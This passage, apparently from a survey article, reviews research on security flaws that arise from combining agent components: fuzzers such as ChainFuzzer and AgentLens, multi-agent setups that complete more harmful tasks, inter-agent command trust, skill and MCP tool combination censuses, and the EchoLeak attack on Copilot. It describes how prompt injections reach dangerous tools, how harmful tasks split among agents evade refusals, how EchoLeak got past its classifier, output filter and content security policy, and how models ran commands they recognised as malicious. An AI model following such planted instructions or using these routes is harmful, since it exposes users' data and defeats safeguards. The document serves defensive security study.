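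ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could pass data to the dangerous ones. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one stores content that the other can read or run. These rules produce too many links, because any two tools that handle text look compatible. A language model therefore discards chains that no realistic task would need, such as one from a document summariser to a tool that creates database indexes.

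This left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found that 183 were correct at every link. The check does not measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed. The language model's filter could remove some that matter, because a planted instruction can ask for a sequence of calls that would make no sense in an ordinary task.

ChainFuzzer next writes a step-by-step request to make the agent follow a chosen chain, then runs the agent and records every call and result. If the agent skips a step or looks for a file that does not exist, a language model edits the relevant part of the request and ChainFuzzer tries again. It accepts a request after five successful runs in a row. In the sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the original request and in 95% after the repairs. ChainFuzzer obtained a reliable request for 2,213 of the 2,388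 chains.

Finally, it puts hostile text either in the user's request or in material that a tool reads, and checks whether the attack succeeds. To count as a success, a network request has to go to an internal address, for example, and injected program code has to produce a visible test result. The rule for system commands is looser, since the hostile text only has to reach the call that would run it.

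ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The whole search took 68 hours. The table shows where the hostile text came from and which operation it reached.

| Operation | User's request | Outside material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Network request | 44 | 53 | 97 |
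| Database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since superseded.

### How much weight the 302 can bear

When Wu and colleagues removed the step that builds chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool vulnerabilities in the full results. This is expected, since that version could test only one tool at a time. The comparison confirms that, under ChainFuzzer's own rules, the other 302 vulnerabilities come from chains. It gives much weaker support to the conclusion that single-tool testing methods would miss most of the problems, because Wu and colleagues did not run any other team's testing tool on the same applications.

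Other parts of ChainFuzzer mattered nearly as much. It found 96 vulnerabilities when it did not repair requests, and 132 when it did not retry after the model's safeguards blocked the first hostile text. So 233 of the findings depended on retrying, and the total could change considerably with a different model.

The count also includes many routes that share a final tool, because the 365 findings end in at most 199 tools. Restricting what a shared tool accepts could close all of its routes at once. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of repair, such as replacing a free-form system command with a fixed template and checking the values that go into it. A reviewer who looked at the tool alone could have recommended the same repair, so for these cases a component-by-component review would do better than the figure of 302 suggests. But the repair does not suit a code tool that exists to run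 whatever script it receives, because a reviewer of that tool has to know where the scripts come from.

In about 62% of the findings, the assumed attacker is the user. Such a user is a serious threat to a company that runs an agent on its own servers for the public, because customers should not be able to run commands there. Someone who runs the agent on their home computer would gain little by attacking it.

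The other 140 findings involve hostile material from outside, as in the mail assistant example. Wu and colleagues do not say how many of these needed several tools, but it must be at least 77, because only 63 findings in the whole study used a single tool. Even in these cases, the agent was following a request that ChainFuzzer had edited until it worked reliably, and ChainFuzzer could insert the hostile text directly into a tool's output. A real attacker would have to get a page into the search results, then wait for someone to ask for a suitable task in suitable words.

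For these reasons, 302 is better treated as a count of routes that a determined tester can open than as a count of attacks that are likely to happen. The study still shows that such chains exist in widely used software. Every application had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like, and the most popular had 198,000.

### Testing one prompt at a time

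AgentFuzz is an earlier tool with a narrower aim. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first fuzzer for "taint-style" vulnerabilities in agents, in which a malicious prompt reaches a security-sensitive operation. It traces the function calls in an agent's code that lead to such operations, then uses a language model to adjust its prompts until one reaches an operation. The paper's conference page reports 23 CVE identifiers (reference numbers in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities), while Wu and colleagues report none for ChainFuzzer.

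Each AgentFuzz test consists of a single prompt. This is enough when one message can carry hostile text to a dangerous function, but some operations become available only after the agent has done earlier work. For example, an agent cannot run a test file until something has created it. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of AgentFuzz left vulnerabilities that depend on such earlier steps to future work.

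### AgentLens and its graph of components

AgentLens, the tool that Lv and colleagues built, starts with a graph of the agent. The nodes are components such as functions, tools and interfaces to the model, and the edges show which component calls another or passes data to it. AgentLens marks components that may have weaknesses, based on public vulnerability reports and its own scan of the code. It also records the agent's safeguards, such as input checks and requests for the user's approval.

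It then looks for paths from a place where an attacker can supply text to an operation that could do harm. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns. The early turns set up an ordinary programming task, and one of them introduces the hostile material. A finding counts only if the agent then violates a security condition the researchers set in advance for that type of vulnerability, and human experts review the result.

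One path in Aider, a programming assistant, shows what the graph can add. In one mode, one model plans a change and a second edits the files. The function call that hands over the plan turns off a check on the second model's input. One of the CVE records concerns this handover, through which instructions in a project's README file (its introductory notes) could reach the editing model. A tester who examined only the editing model's normal input would see the check working.

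Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five popular coding agents, using Anthropic's since-superseded Claude Opus 4.6. AgentLens produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE identifiers. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes.

Unlike the ChainFuzzer study, the AgentLens study compares its tool with others. The table shows the confirmed findings of AgentLens, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, which inspects an agent's code and settings without running it.

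| Application | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

AgentLens has a clear lead on both applications, but two applications are a small sample, and its developers ran the comparison themselves. Its lead also has several causes. On Aider, AgentFuzz identified 171 chains of function calls, many of them outside the program's normal use. It generated 30 opening prompts for the rest, none of which reached a dangerous operation. Agent Audit raised many false alarms, including warnings about dummy passwords in test files. AgentLens uses longer conversations and information about the agent's safeguards, so its extra findings do not all come from following connections between components. In a separate test on Aider, removing any one of the graph, the multi-turn conversations, the weakness labels or the information about safeguards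 reduced the number of findings.

Many of the findings may not be interaction vulnerabilities. The paths averaged about two marked weaknesses each, but those for one agent, MetaGPT, averaged exactly one, so its six findings probably did not combine weaknesses. One of the published records concerns a coding agent that sends a login code over an unencrypted connection, which is an ordinary defect.

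Even the paper's main case study looks more like a chain of ordinary defects. A README file gives Aider the address of a cloud server's metadata service, an internal address that can expose the server's credentials. One function extracts the address and asks the user for permission to fetch it, and a second fetches it. Neither checks whether the address is internal. Knowing the path between the functions helps a tester demonstrate the attack, but a reviewer could notice the missing check in either function, and adding it to the second would be enough to stop the attack.

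AgentLens could also miss interaction vulnerabilities that involve no such defect, because it builds its paths around components that already look weak.

The study offers some evidence of what AgentLens misses, which is rare in this field. Lv and colleagues collected 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 without AgentLens found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. All 20 vulnerabilities were already known and the researchers could reproduce them, so the 75% detection rate may not apply to more obscure ones.

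### The same model in different arrangements

These tools look for weaknesses in existing systems. Changing the connections between components while keeping the model the same gives more direct evidence that the connections matter. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues did this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), using harmful requests that a system should refuse: 100 web browser tasks, 160 requests to write malicious programs and 44 desktop computer tasks. They also measured performance on harmless tasks.

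The study compared 13 arrangements of agents. In the simplest, a single agent has every tool. In a star, a coordinator receives the user's request and sends instructions to other agents, which cannot communicate with each other. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can delegate work to any other. Some arrangements also divide the tools among specialists, so that one agent can only click and another can only type.

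The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that the system completed when every agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Arrangement | Browser | Malicious code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star, one other agent, general plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star, one other agent, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Star, one other agent, one step at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
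| Star, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

One browser task was to send an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the star with four specialists, the coordinator told one specialist what to type in each field and another to click the send button, and the email went out. Each specialist started with an empty context and saw only its own instruction. The attacker had to divide up the harmful task in the earlier experiments on combinations of safe models, but here the product did so automatically.

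Hagag and colleagues argue that dividing a task among specialists hides its harmful purpose from each of them. That explains why the specialists comply, but it doesn't fully explain the results, because the coordinator, like the single agent, receives the whole request. The single agent refused 75% of the browser tasks at the planning stage, while the system with two specialists refused 40%. Differences between the coordinator's and the single agent's standing instructions may partly explain this gap. The researchers also suggest that coordinators divide tasks without judging whether they are safe.

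A coordinator that plans a phishing email has arguably failed its own specification, so this is an imperfect example of an interaction vulnerability. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on component tests, because a red team that tested GPT-4o as a single browser agent would report that it completed 10% of the harmful tasks, while a customer's two-specialist version would complete 38%.

Tests of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem to the customer either, because the two-specialist system completed 40 of the 42 harmless browser tasks, compared with 39 for the single agent.

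No simple rule corrects the single-agent result. The star was the riskiest way to connect four specialist agents for browser tasks, while the chain was the riskiest for malicious code. The chain ran from design to code, review and test, and Hagag and colleagues think this order made harmful requests look like normal specifications by the time they reached the later agents. Letting agents see each other's actions and reasoning had no consistent effect. It reduced the rate of completed malicious programs from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star.

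Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the desktop, for example, 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven. Small differences may also reflect grading errors, because language models judged the outcomes. After correcting the errors they had found, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining records and found that 7% were wrong. Errors at that rate could easily explain a difference of a few percentage points, but could not plausibly explain the rise from 10% to 38%.

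### Stronger models and partial failures

The effect also depended heavily on the model. The next table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Chain, four specialists | Mesh, four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
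| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 26 | 36 |

Newer models have superseded all six. GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the six, also completed almost none of the malicious programs, at most two out of 160 in the chain. This suggests that better training can remove most of the effect for some kinds of task. Older or cheaper models may not give developers the same protection.

Hagag and colleagues separately counted cases in which the system took at least one harmful action but did not finish the task. For GPT-5.4 on browser tasks, these made up 3% of cases with a single agent and 25% when a coordinator gave a detailed plan to one other agent. With completed tasks included, the share of cases with harmful activity rose from 3% to 28%, but a summary that reported only completed tasks would show a rise from 0% to 3%. An unfinished attack might still send a message or change a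 record before it stops.

GPT-5.4 was less reliable on the desktop. It completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks as a single agent and 15.9% when a coordinator worked with one other agent, a difference of only two tasks.

Hagag and colleagues tested only attacks by malicious users, not text planted by third parties, and their systems had no monitoring agents or other run-time defences. Their results therefore cannot show which arrangement would best resist an attack like the one on the mail assistant.

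### Requests from another agent

An attack by a third party can also pass from one agent to another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models would run a malicious program that reached them by three routes. In the first, a user asked the agent to run it. In the second, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document containing a hidden instruction. In the third, the agent that read the document had no access to a terminal, so it passed the instruction to a second agent that had access.

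The researchers tested 18 models, all from July 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these too. The attack succeeded against 17 models when it came from the user, 15 when it came from a document and all 18 when it came from another agent. Five models identified the user's command as malicious and ran it anyway.

These figures count a model as vulnerable if it failed even once. The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and tried each up to three times, so a model had as many as 18 chances to fail on each route. Counting any failure makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but it hides differences in how often the models resisted. The number of versions that worked shows these differences in more detail.

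| Model | From the user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | 80 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 88 of 108 |

Only Llama 4 refused every version from the user but complied with another agent. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted every document but also complied with another agent. Across all the models, the success rate rose fairly little, from 74% of versions when they came from the user to 81% when they came from another agent. Six models were more vulnerable to another agent than to the user, seven were equally vulnerable and five were less so. The large increases were mostly in models that had resisted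 the user well, which are the models a careful developer would be most likely to choose based on a single-agent test.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their experiment does not quite establish this because more than the sender changed. When the command came from a user or a document, it came with insistent text urging the model to run it. Some models may have refused those commands because the insistence looked suspicious. The second agent received the command without that text, and its standing instructions said that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. A useful control would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions.

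In these tests, putting one agent in charge of reading documents and another in charge of the terminal often removed the signs that would have led the second agent to refuse, though a developer might reasonably expect the separation to help. According to He, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, most frameworks for building such systems let agents act on the messages they receive without verifying them.

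The separation did help in one follow-up test. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that checks whether another computer responds, and tested it with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker could still add a command to the tool's input through the user's request or a document. But when the request came through another agent, the second agent picked out the computer's address and ignored the rest, so the attack failed with all three models. The attack succeeded with all three when the researchers supplied a file-search tool that can also run other programs. A test of two connected agents therefore needs repeating whenever one of them gets a new tool.

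## Measurements of published tools and skills

ChainFuzzer and AgentLens look for dangerous paths in agents that a developer has assembled. Many users assemble their own agents by installing skills and connecting MCP servers from public catalogues, so researchers have begun counting how many published skills and tools could be dangerous in combination. Their results range from about 4% of pairs of skills to two confirmed cases among more than a million pairs. Much of the difference arises because the teams define "dangerous" differently.

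### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

Spera's theorem shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how often it happens in ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. They attempted to download 5,128 skills and obtained 1,520. They logged 286 of the failures, and 269 of those skills were available on a later attempt, so faults in the downloading software probably explain much of the loss.

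Wang and colleagues' scanner searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network, receiving it, reading environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), using stored credentials, starting other programs, and collecting information about the computer. They also listed ten forbidden patterns, each a set of capabilities that together would allow a type of attack. For example, the "data exfiltration" pattern combines reading files with sending data.

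The scanner found a complete forbidden pattern in 869 skills. The other 651 passed individually and form 651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs. For each pair, the scanner pooled the two skills' capabilities and checked whether the pool contained a forbidden pattern. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as a ceiling because the scanner errs heavily towards raising alarms. For example, it can mark a skill as using credentials because the instructions say that no API keys are needed. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the scanner was only slightly better than chance. Pooling also assumes that the agent can use every installed skill in the same session, with no isolation between them.

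The percentage also applies to a fairly careful user, because the pair count excludes the 57% of skills that the scanner's rules classify as dangerous on their own.

### Pairs and pair-pattern matches

One pair of skills can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. For example, if one skill can read files and use stored credentials and another can send data, the pair counts as three matches, for data exfiltration, "credential theft" (credentials plus sending) and the "lethal trifecta" (all three capabilities).

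Wang and colleagues audited 200 matches, 20 for each pattern. Two language models judged each match, and a human reviewer made the decision after seeing both verdicts. A match was valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the attack was plausible. The reviewer upheld 39 of the 200. Because some patterns are much more common than others, the researchers weighted each pattern's rate of valid matches by its share of all matches.

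| Pattern | Upheld | Share of all matches | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 2 of 20 | 42.7% | 4.27 points |
| Environment exfiltration | 5 of 20 | 22.6% | 5.65 points |
| Credential theft | 5 of 20 | 17.2% | 4.30 points |
| Lethal trifecta | 5 of 20 | 8.9% | 2.23 points |
| Other six patterns | 22 of 120 | 8.7% | 1.77 points |

The contributions add up to 18.2%, which implies about 14,356 valid matches out of 78,878.

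If flagged pairs are valid at the same rate as matches, about 4% of all pairs (18.2% of 22.25%), or roughly 8,600, are risky. The rates can differ because a pair can have several matches. For example, if ten flagged pairs have 20 matches between them and a reviewer upholds four, 40% of the flagged pairs are risky if those four matches belong to different pairs, but only 10% are if they all belong to one. Some valid matches probably do belong to the same pair, because every lethal trifecta match comes with two shorter ones, so the true figure could be below 4%.

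An upper bound can be calculated without that assumption. Every risky pair has at least one valid match, so at most 14,356 of the 211,575 pairs, or 6.8%, are risky. This bound still depends on the 18.2% estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. At the top of that interval, the bound would be about 10%.

The audit is the weakest step. Data exfiltration carries 42.7% of the weight in the average, but the audit upheld only two matches in that category, and a third would have raised the average by more than two points. The reviewer never overruled the models in the 159 cases where they agreed, so 23 of the 39 valid verdicts rest on one person's choice between two conflicting opinions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they need a second reviewer who has not seen the models' answers.

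Even so, a 4% rate would matter. A user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which about two would be risky on average.

### Whether models act on the combination

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would do what a risky pair of skills appears to allow. They chose 13 pairs that fit the "dropper" pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. All 13 included the same popular skill for Apple Notes. They gave the model both skills' instructions and asked it directly to carry out the download. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the program in 36. The researchers recorded the commands but did not establish whether any program was downloaded or ran.

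Results differed widely between models. A more tightly isolated repeat used three pairs and nine trials per model. Haiku issued both commands in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six models from other developers, which had no tools and could only answer in text, complied fully in between one and nine of the nine trials. Newer models have since replaced all three Claude models.

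In a control experiment, the researchers kept the request fixed and changed only the installed skills. They ran each of the six text-only models three times.

| Installed skills | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Apple Notes skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Partner skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| Dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, when the models agreed to something they had no means of doing. If the dropper pair had prompted the behaviour, compliance should have been highest in the last row. Willingness therefore depended mainly on the request and the model. The installed skills matter because they can give the agent the means to act. Harm requires both willingness and means, and a developer can change one without the other. A more cautious model may refuse an action that remains available, while removing a skill can make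 the action unavailable to a model that would otherwise take it.

For the same request and the same pairs, compliance ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model, so multiplying the 4% by a compliance rate would not give the rate of successful attacks.

The experiment is less informative about reach because every model in the Claude trials had a general tool for running commands, which can download and run a program without any skill. A better test would remove the general tool, let each skill supply one capability through its own tool, and compare agents that have the first skill, the second or both. The direct requests also came from the user, unlike the attack on the mail assistant. When the researchers hid the instruction in a file instead, Haiku followed it in none of nine trials and Sonnet in none of eight.

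### Three roles on MCP servers

A theft like the one from the mail assistant needs tools to take in outside text, read private data and send data out. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers could do each of these.

A language model read the tools' descriptions, and after a human check, 5,666 tools looked potentially useful to a thief. The researchers then tried these tools in Cursor, a programming assistant, using planted test data where they could. Three reviewers checked the outcomes, and 1,062 of the 5,666 tools passed.

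| Role | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one role | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |
| All three roles | 2 | 2 |

This measurement is more demanding than a search for suspicious words, because each tool had to perform its role in a working application. It probably undercounts, because about 30% of the servers relied on outside services that the researchers could not easily register for, and others needed databases or desktop programs that were too costly to set up.

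An assessor who examined the servers one at a time would find all three roles on only two of them. But an agent can connect to several servers at once. If someone connected five of the 1,360 at random, the chance of covering all three roles would be roughly 1 in 22, and with ten servers about 1 in 5. People don't choose servers at random, and the real chance may well be higher. Someone who wants help with office work has good reason to connect the web, their files and their email, which together cover all three roles.

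### Ten assembled chains

Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete chains from popular tools. Nine combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, a user asked Cursor for something routine, and the material Cursor fetched contained a planted instruction. The trial succeeded if private data reached the researchers' chosen destination.

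| Source of outside text | Private data | Way out | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page (Fetch) | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page (Playwright) | Desktop Commander settings | Notion | 7 |
| Web page (HAL) | Excel workbook | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page (Web Fetcher) | Slack messages | Instantly campaign | 4 |
| Gmail message | Record of recent tool calls | New issue through Mcp-Proxy | 3 |
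| Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
| Web page (GitMCP) | Environment variables | Slack | 2 |
| Web page (FireCrawl) | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
| Web page (Web Research) | Database contents | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page (Bright Data) | Monday.com board | Discogs folder name | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues report that nine of the ten chains worked, counting a chain as working if any trial succeeded. The success rate across all 100 trials was 36%. They think chains work better when the tools have related purposes. The chain that never worked required the model to copy someone's work plans into the name of a folder in a record collection. An attacker who can guess which tools a victim has would presumably avoid such a combination.

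The choice of model made more difference than the choice of client program. The researchers tested the first chain in the table with seven models, up to five client programs and three wordings of the planted instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted in all 75 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. Because the tools were identical throughout, these results support distinguishing what a combination of tools permits from what a model does with it. All these models now have successors, and three fixed wordings are a mild test.

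### Android app pairs

A decade earlier, researchers were analysing pairs of phone apps for the same kind of problem. An Android app needs permission to read something like the user's contacts, but it can also send requests to other apps. If one of those apps has the permission and fulfils requests it should refuse, it becomes a confused deputy. COVERT, which Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues published in 2015, analyses apps together to find permissions that leak from one to another. In 2017, Liu, Cai and colleagues used a system called MR-Droid to extend the analysis of communication between apps to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. Wang and colleagues took their pairwise method from this work.

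MR-Droid covered about 60 times as many pairs as the skill study, and the Android researchers had more reliable evidence to work from. An app's manifest declares how it communicates, and the operating system enforces those declarations predictably, so an analyst can largely determine from the files whether one app's request would reach another. Between two skills, the model selects what to pass on, and its selection can change with the wording of a request. The MCP census has the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues could establish that a tool sends email, but had to run each chain repeatedly to learn how often a model would use it to send stolen data.

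In both measurements, the scanner can mislabel what an app or a skill does, and it finds only the patterns on its list. The 13 million is the number of pairs the researchers analysed, not the number that were dangerous, so it provides no Android rate to compare with the 4%.

### Chains on a single server

MCP has grown since the first census. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* (2026) counted 98,542 remote servers that offered at least one tool, about 72 times as many as Zhao and colleagues had examined.

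*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest search for chains, covering 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools collected in 2025. Its system, SCAN-MCP, checks chains of up to four tools on the same server. It produced 27,123 reports of possible vulnerabilities, of which 8,422 involved a chain. At this stage, a report is a language model's sketch of a possible attack, so these totals are not counts of vulnerabilities.

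The researchers tried to reproduce every report for a random sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chains, which came from nine servers. They then tried the last tool in each chain alone, with the same starting conditions and privileges, and could not produce the harmful effect in any of the 19 cases. This check is close to the test in the definition of an interaction vulnerability, and it provides much better evidence than a pair of matching labels.

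Zha and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the sample, in configurations that examine each tool separately, and the scanners reported none of the 19 chains. A language model that only read the source code found six. SCAN-MCP misses some chains too, since a version with looser filters found eight more confirmed chains, though it also raised many more false alarms. Nine servers in 100 is therefore a minimum for this sample. It is a rough estimate for the whole collection, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 16%.

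Nine in 100 is far more than the two in 1,360 that had all three roles for data theft, but Zha and colleagues look for many kinds of harm, and their attacker can call the tools directly. In one example, one tool runs commands unless they contain banned words, and a second tool writes files. The attacker uses the second tool to write a banned command into a file, then has the first tool run the file. The fault is in the combination if the first tool is specified only to check the wording of commands. If it is also meant to prevent deletions, it is defective alone.

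Maintainers can also find this question hard. The team behind a popular browser automation server ruled a confirmed finding out of scope, but later patched the behaviour.

### Two cases in 1.26 million pairs

A stricter study, *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer dangerous combinations of skills. It scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Independent analysts confirmed 53 findings within single skills but only two that required more than one skill. The skills form about 1.26 million pairs, so a rate of 4% would have meant around 50,000 dangerous pairs.

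The first combination pairs a skill that retrieves past conversations with one that posts to Slack. If an old conversation contains a planted instruction, retrieving it can lead the agent to send private information to Slack. In the second, one skill monitors news feeds and another diagnoses login problems by contacting a server with the user's access token. A planted feed item gives the agent the attacker's address, and the diagnostic skill sends the token there. The scanner had found no problems in any of the four skills when it checked each one alone.

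Gandhi and colleagues tested both attacks on two agents that had permission to run commands without asking.

| Combination | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history and Slack | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| News feed and login diagnosis | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Much of the gap comes from different standards of proof. Wang and colleagues can count a file reader combined with a network tool if an attack is plausible. Gandhi and colleagues require evidence from the skills' files that one skill's output can reach the next in documented use, without the user choosing it, and that the result exceeds what the user authorised. Skills in popular repositories may also be better than average. The scanner may have missed some combinations too, as its creators measured how many real flaws it misses only for single skills. The 4% and the two cases are best treated as loose and strict answers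 to similar questions.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an even looser method, linking skills by category based on general labels for what they do. It audited 2,500 ClawHub skills and found that the high-risk ones form a single connected network, but a few common labels can connect almost everything under this method.

### What people install, permit and attack

These counts weight every published skill or server equally, regardless of how many people use it. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides data on real installations. It examined 20,947 public repositories and reconstructed 5,106 lists of skills that the Claude Code agent would load together. The study covered interference between skills, not attacks. It estimates that nearly one in four installed skills shares a list with another that does the same job, partly because projects copy whole collections,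 so the skills installed together are far from a random selection.

Running a scanner over those lists would give a more useful rate than running it over every possible pair. The scan would still be incomplete, because the skills and plugins that people install themselves rarely appear in public repositories. *Ads for Agents* collected MCP servers from users' configuration files on GitHub, so a similar study of servers looks feasible.

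Measurements can also be limited to the servers that researchers manage to run. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) began with 21,097 catalogue listings, but only 7,222 reached its measurement stage, which excluded remotely hosted services. Of those, 86.3% of the servers written in Python started successfully, compared with only 11.9% of those written in Rust. Results from such a sample provide little evidence about remote services, which *Ads for Agents* counted. They can also go out of date without any visible sign, because a server's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) investigates this problem.

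Permissions depend on the application that connects the tools. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that the protocol standardises communication with servers but leaves boundaries inside the application unspecified. Its example is NextChat, a chat program that passes tool calls on without a check. The same two servers could therefore be dangerous in NextChat and fairly safe in a program that asks the user before sending anything. Zhao and colleagues ran their chains with automatic approval, so their success rates apply most directly to users who approve everything automatically. Public figures they cite suggest that this is about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones.

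None of these counts shows that anyone has attacked a real user by combining benign components. Attackers do use the registries. Gandhi and colleagues cite an analysis of one campaign that placed 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub. But an attacker who can persuade people to install a malicious skill has little need to find two benign ones that can be exploited together. If registries became better at removing malicious skills, attackers would have more reason to look for such combinations.

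## Case reports from deployed AI products

Case reports show which combinations of components have caused flaws in products that people were already using. The same questions apply to each case: which components were involved, what each one did correctly, which connection failed, what assessment came before, who found the flaw and what fixed it. The question about earlier assessments is usually the hardest to answer. If no earlier assessment is on record, the case is not evidence that one missed the flaw.

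### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches that person's mail, files and chat history and passes the relevant passages to a language model. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but the passages can include text from emails sent by anyone outside.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a way to steal data from Copilot with a single email and reported it to Microsoft. The attack worked when the victim later asked Copilot a question on a subject the email appeared to cover, and it did not require the victim to click on anything.

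The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, had to get through several layers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' own account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add a case study. The layers worked like this:

1. Copilot's search had to select the attacker's email. Aim Labs wrote a long email that seemed to deal with many ordinary office subjects, so it matched many questions.
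2. A classifier, a learned component that looks for prompt injections, checked the email and let it through. The planted instructions read like a request to the person who received the email.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and added it to a web address that belonged to the attacker.
4. An output filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The notation that the model uses for formatting allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them.
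5. The link was for an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the victim's browser would request the address, with the stolen data in it, as soon as the answer appeared.
6. The page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams address was, and a service at that address fetches outside content on request. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

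The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so the victim would see only what looked like a broken image.

The output filter had an ordinary defect that a tester could have found with only the filter and a list of the ways to write a link. The classifier is harder to judge without knowing how many misses Microsoft was willing to accept.

The last layer looks like a real interaction vulnerability. The policy limited images to approved sites, and the Teams service fetched outside content, as designed. Together they let the page send data to any site, which the policy was meant to prevent. Removing the Teams address from the approved list or restricting the Teams service to approved sites would have closed this route. A reviewer who read only the policy would have seen a list of reputable addresses. Aim Labs checked how an attacker could use each one. It first found a SharePoint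 service that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and then the Teams service, which required no action from the victim.

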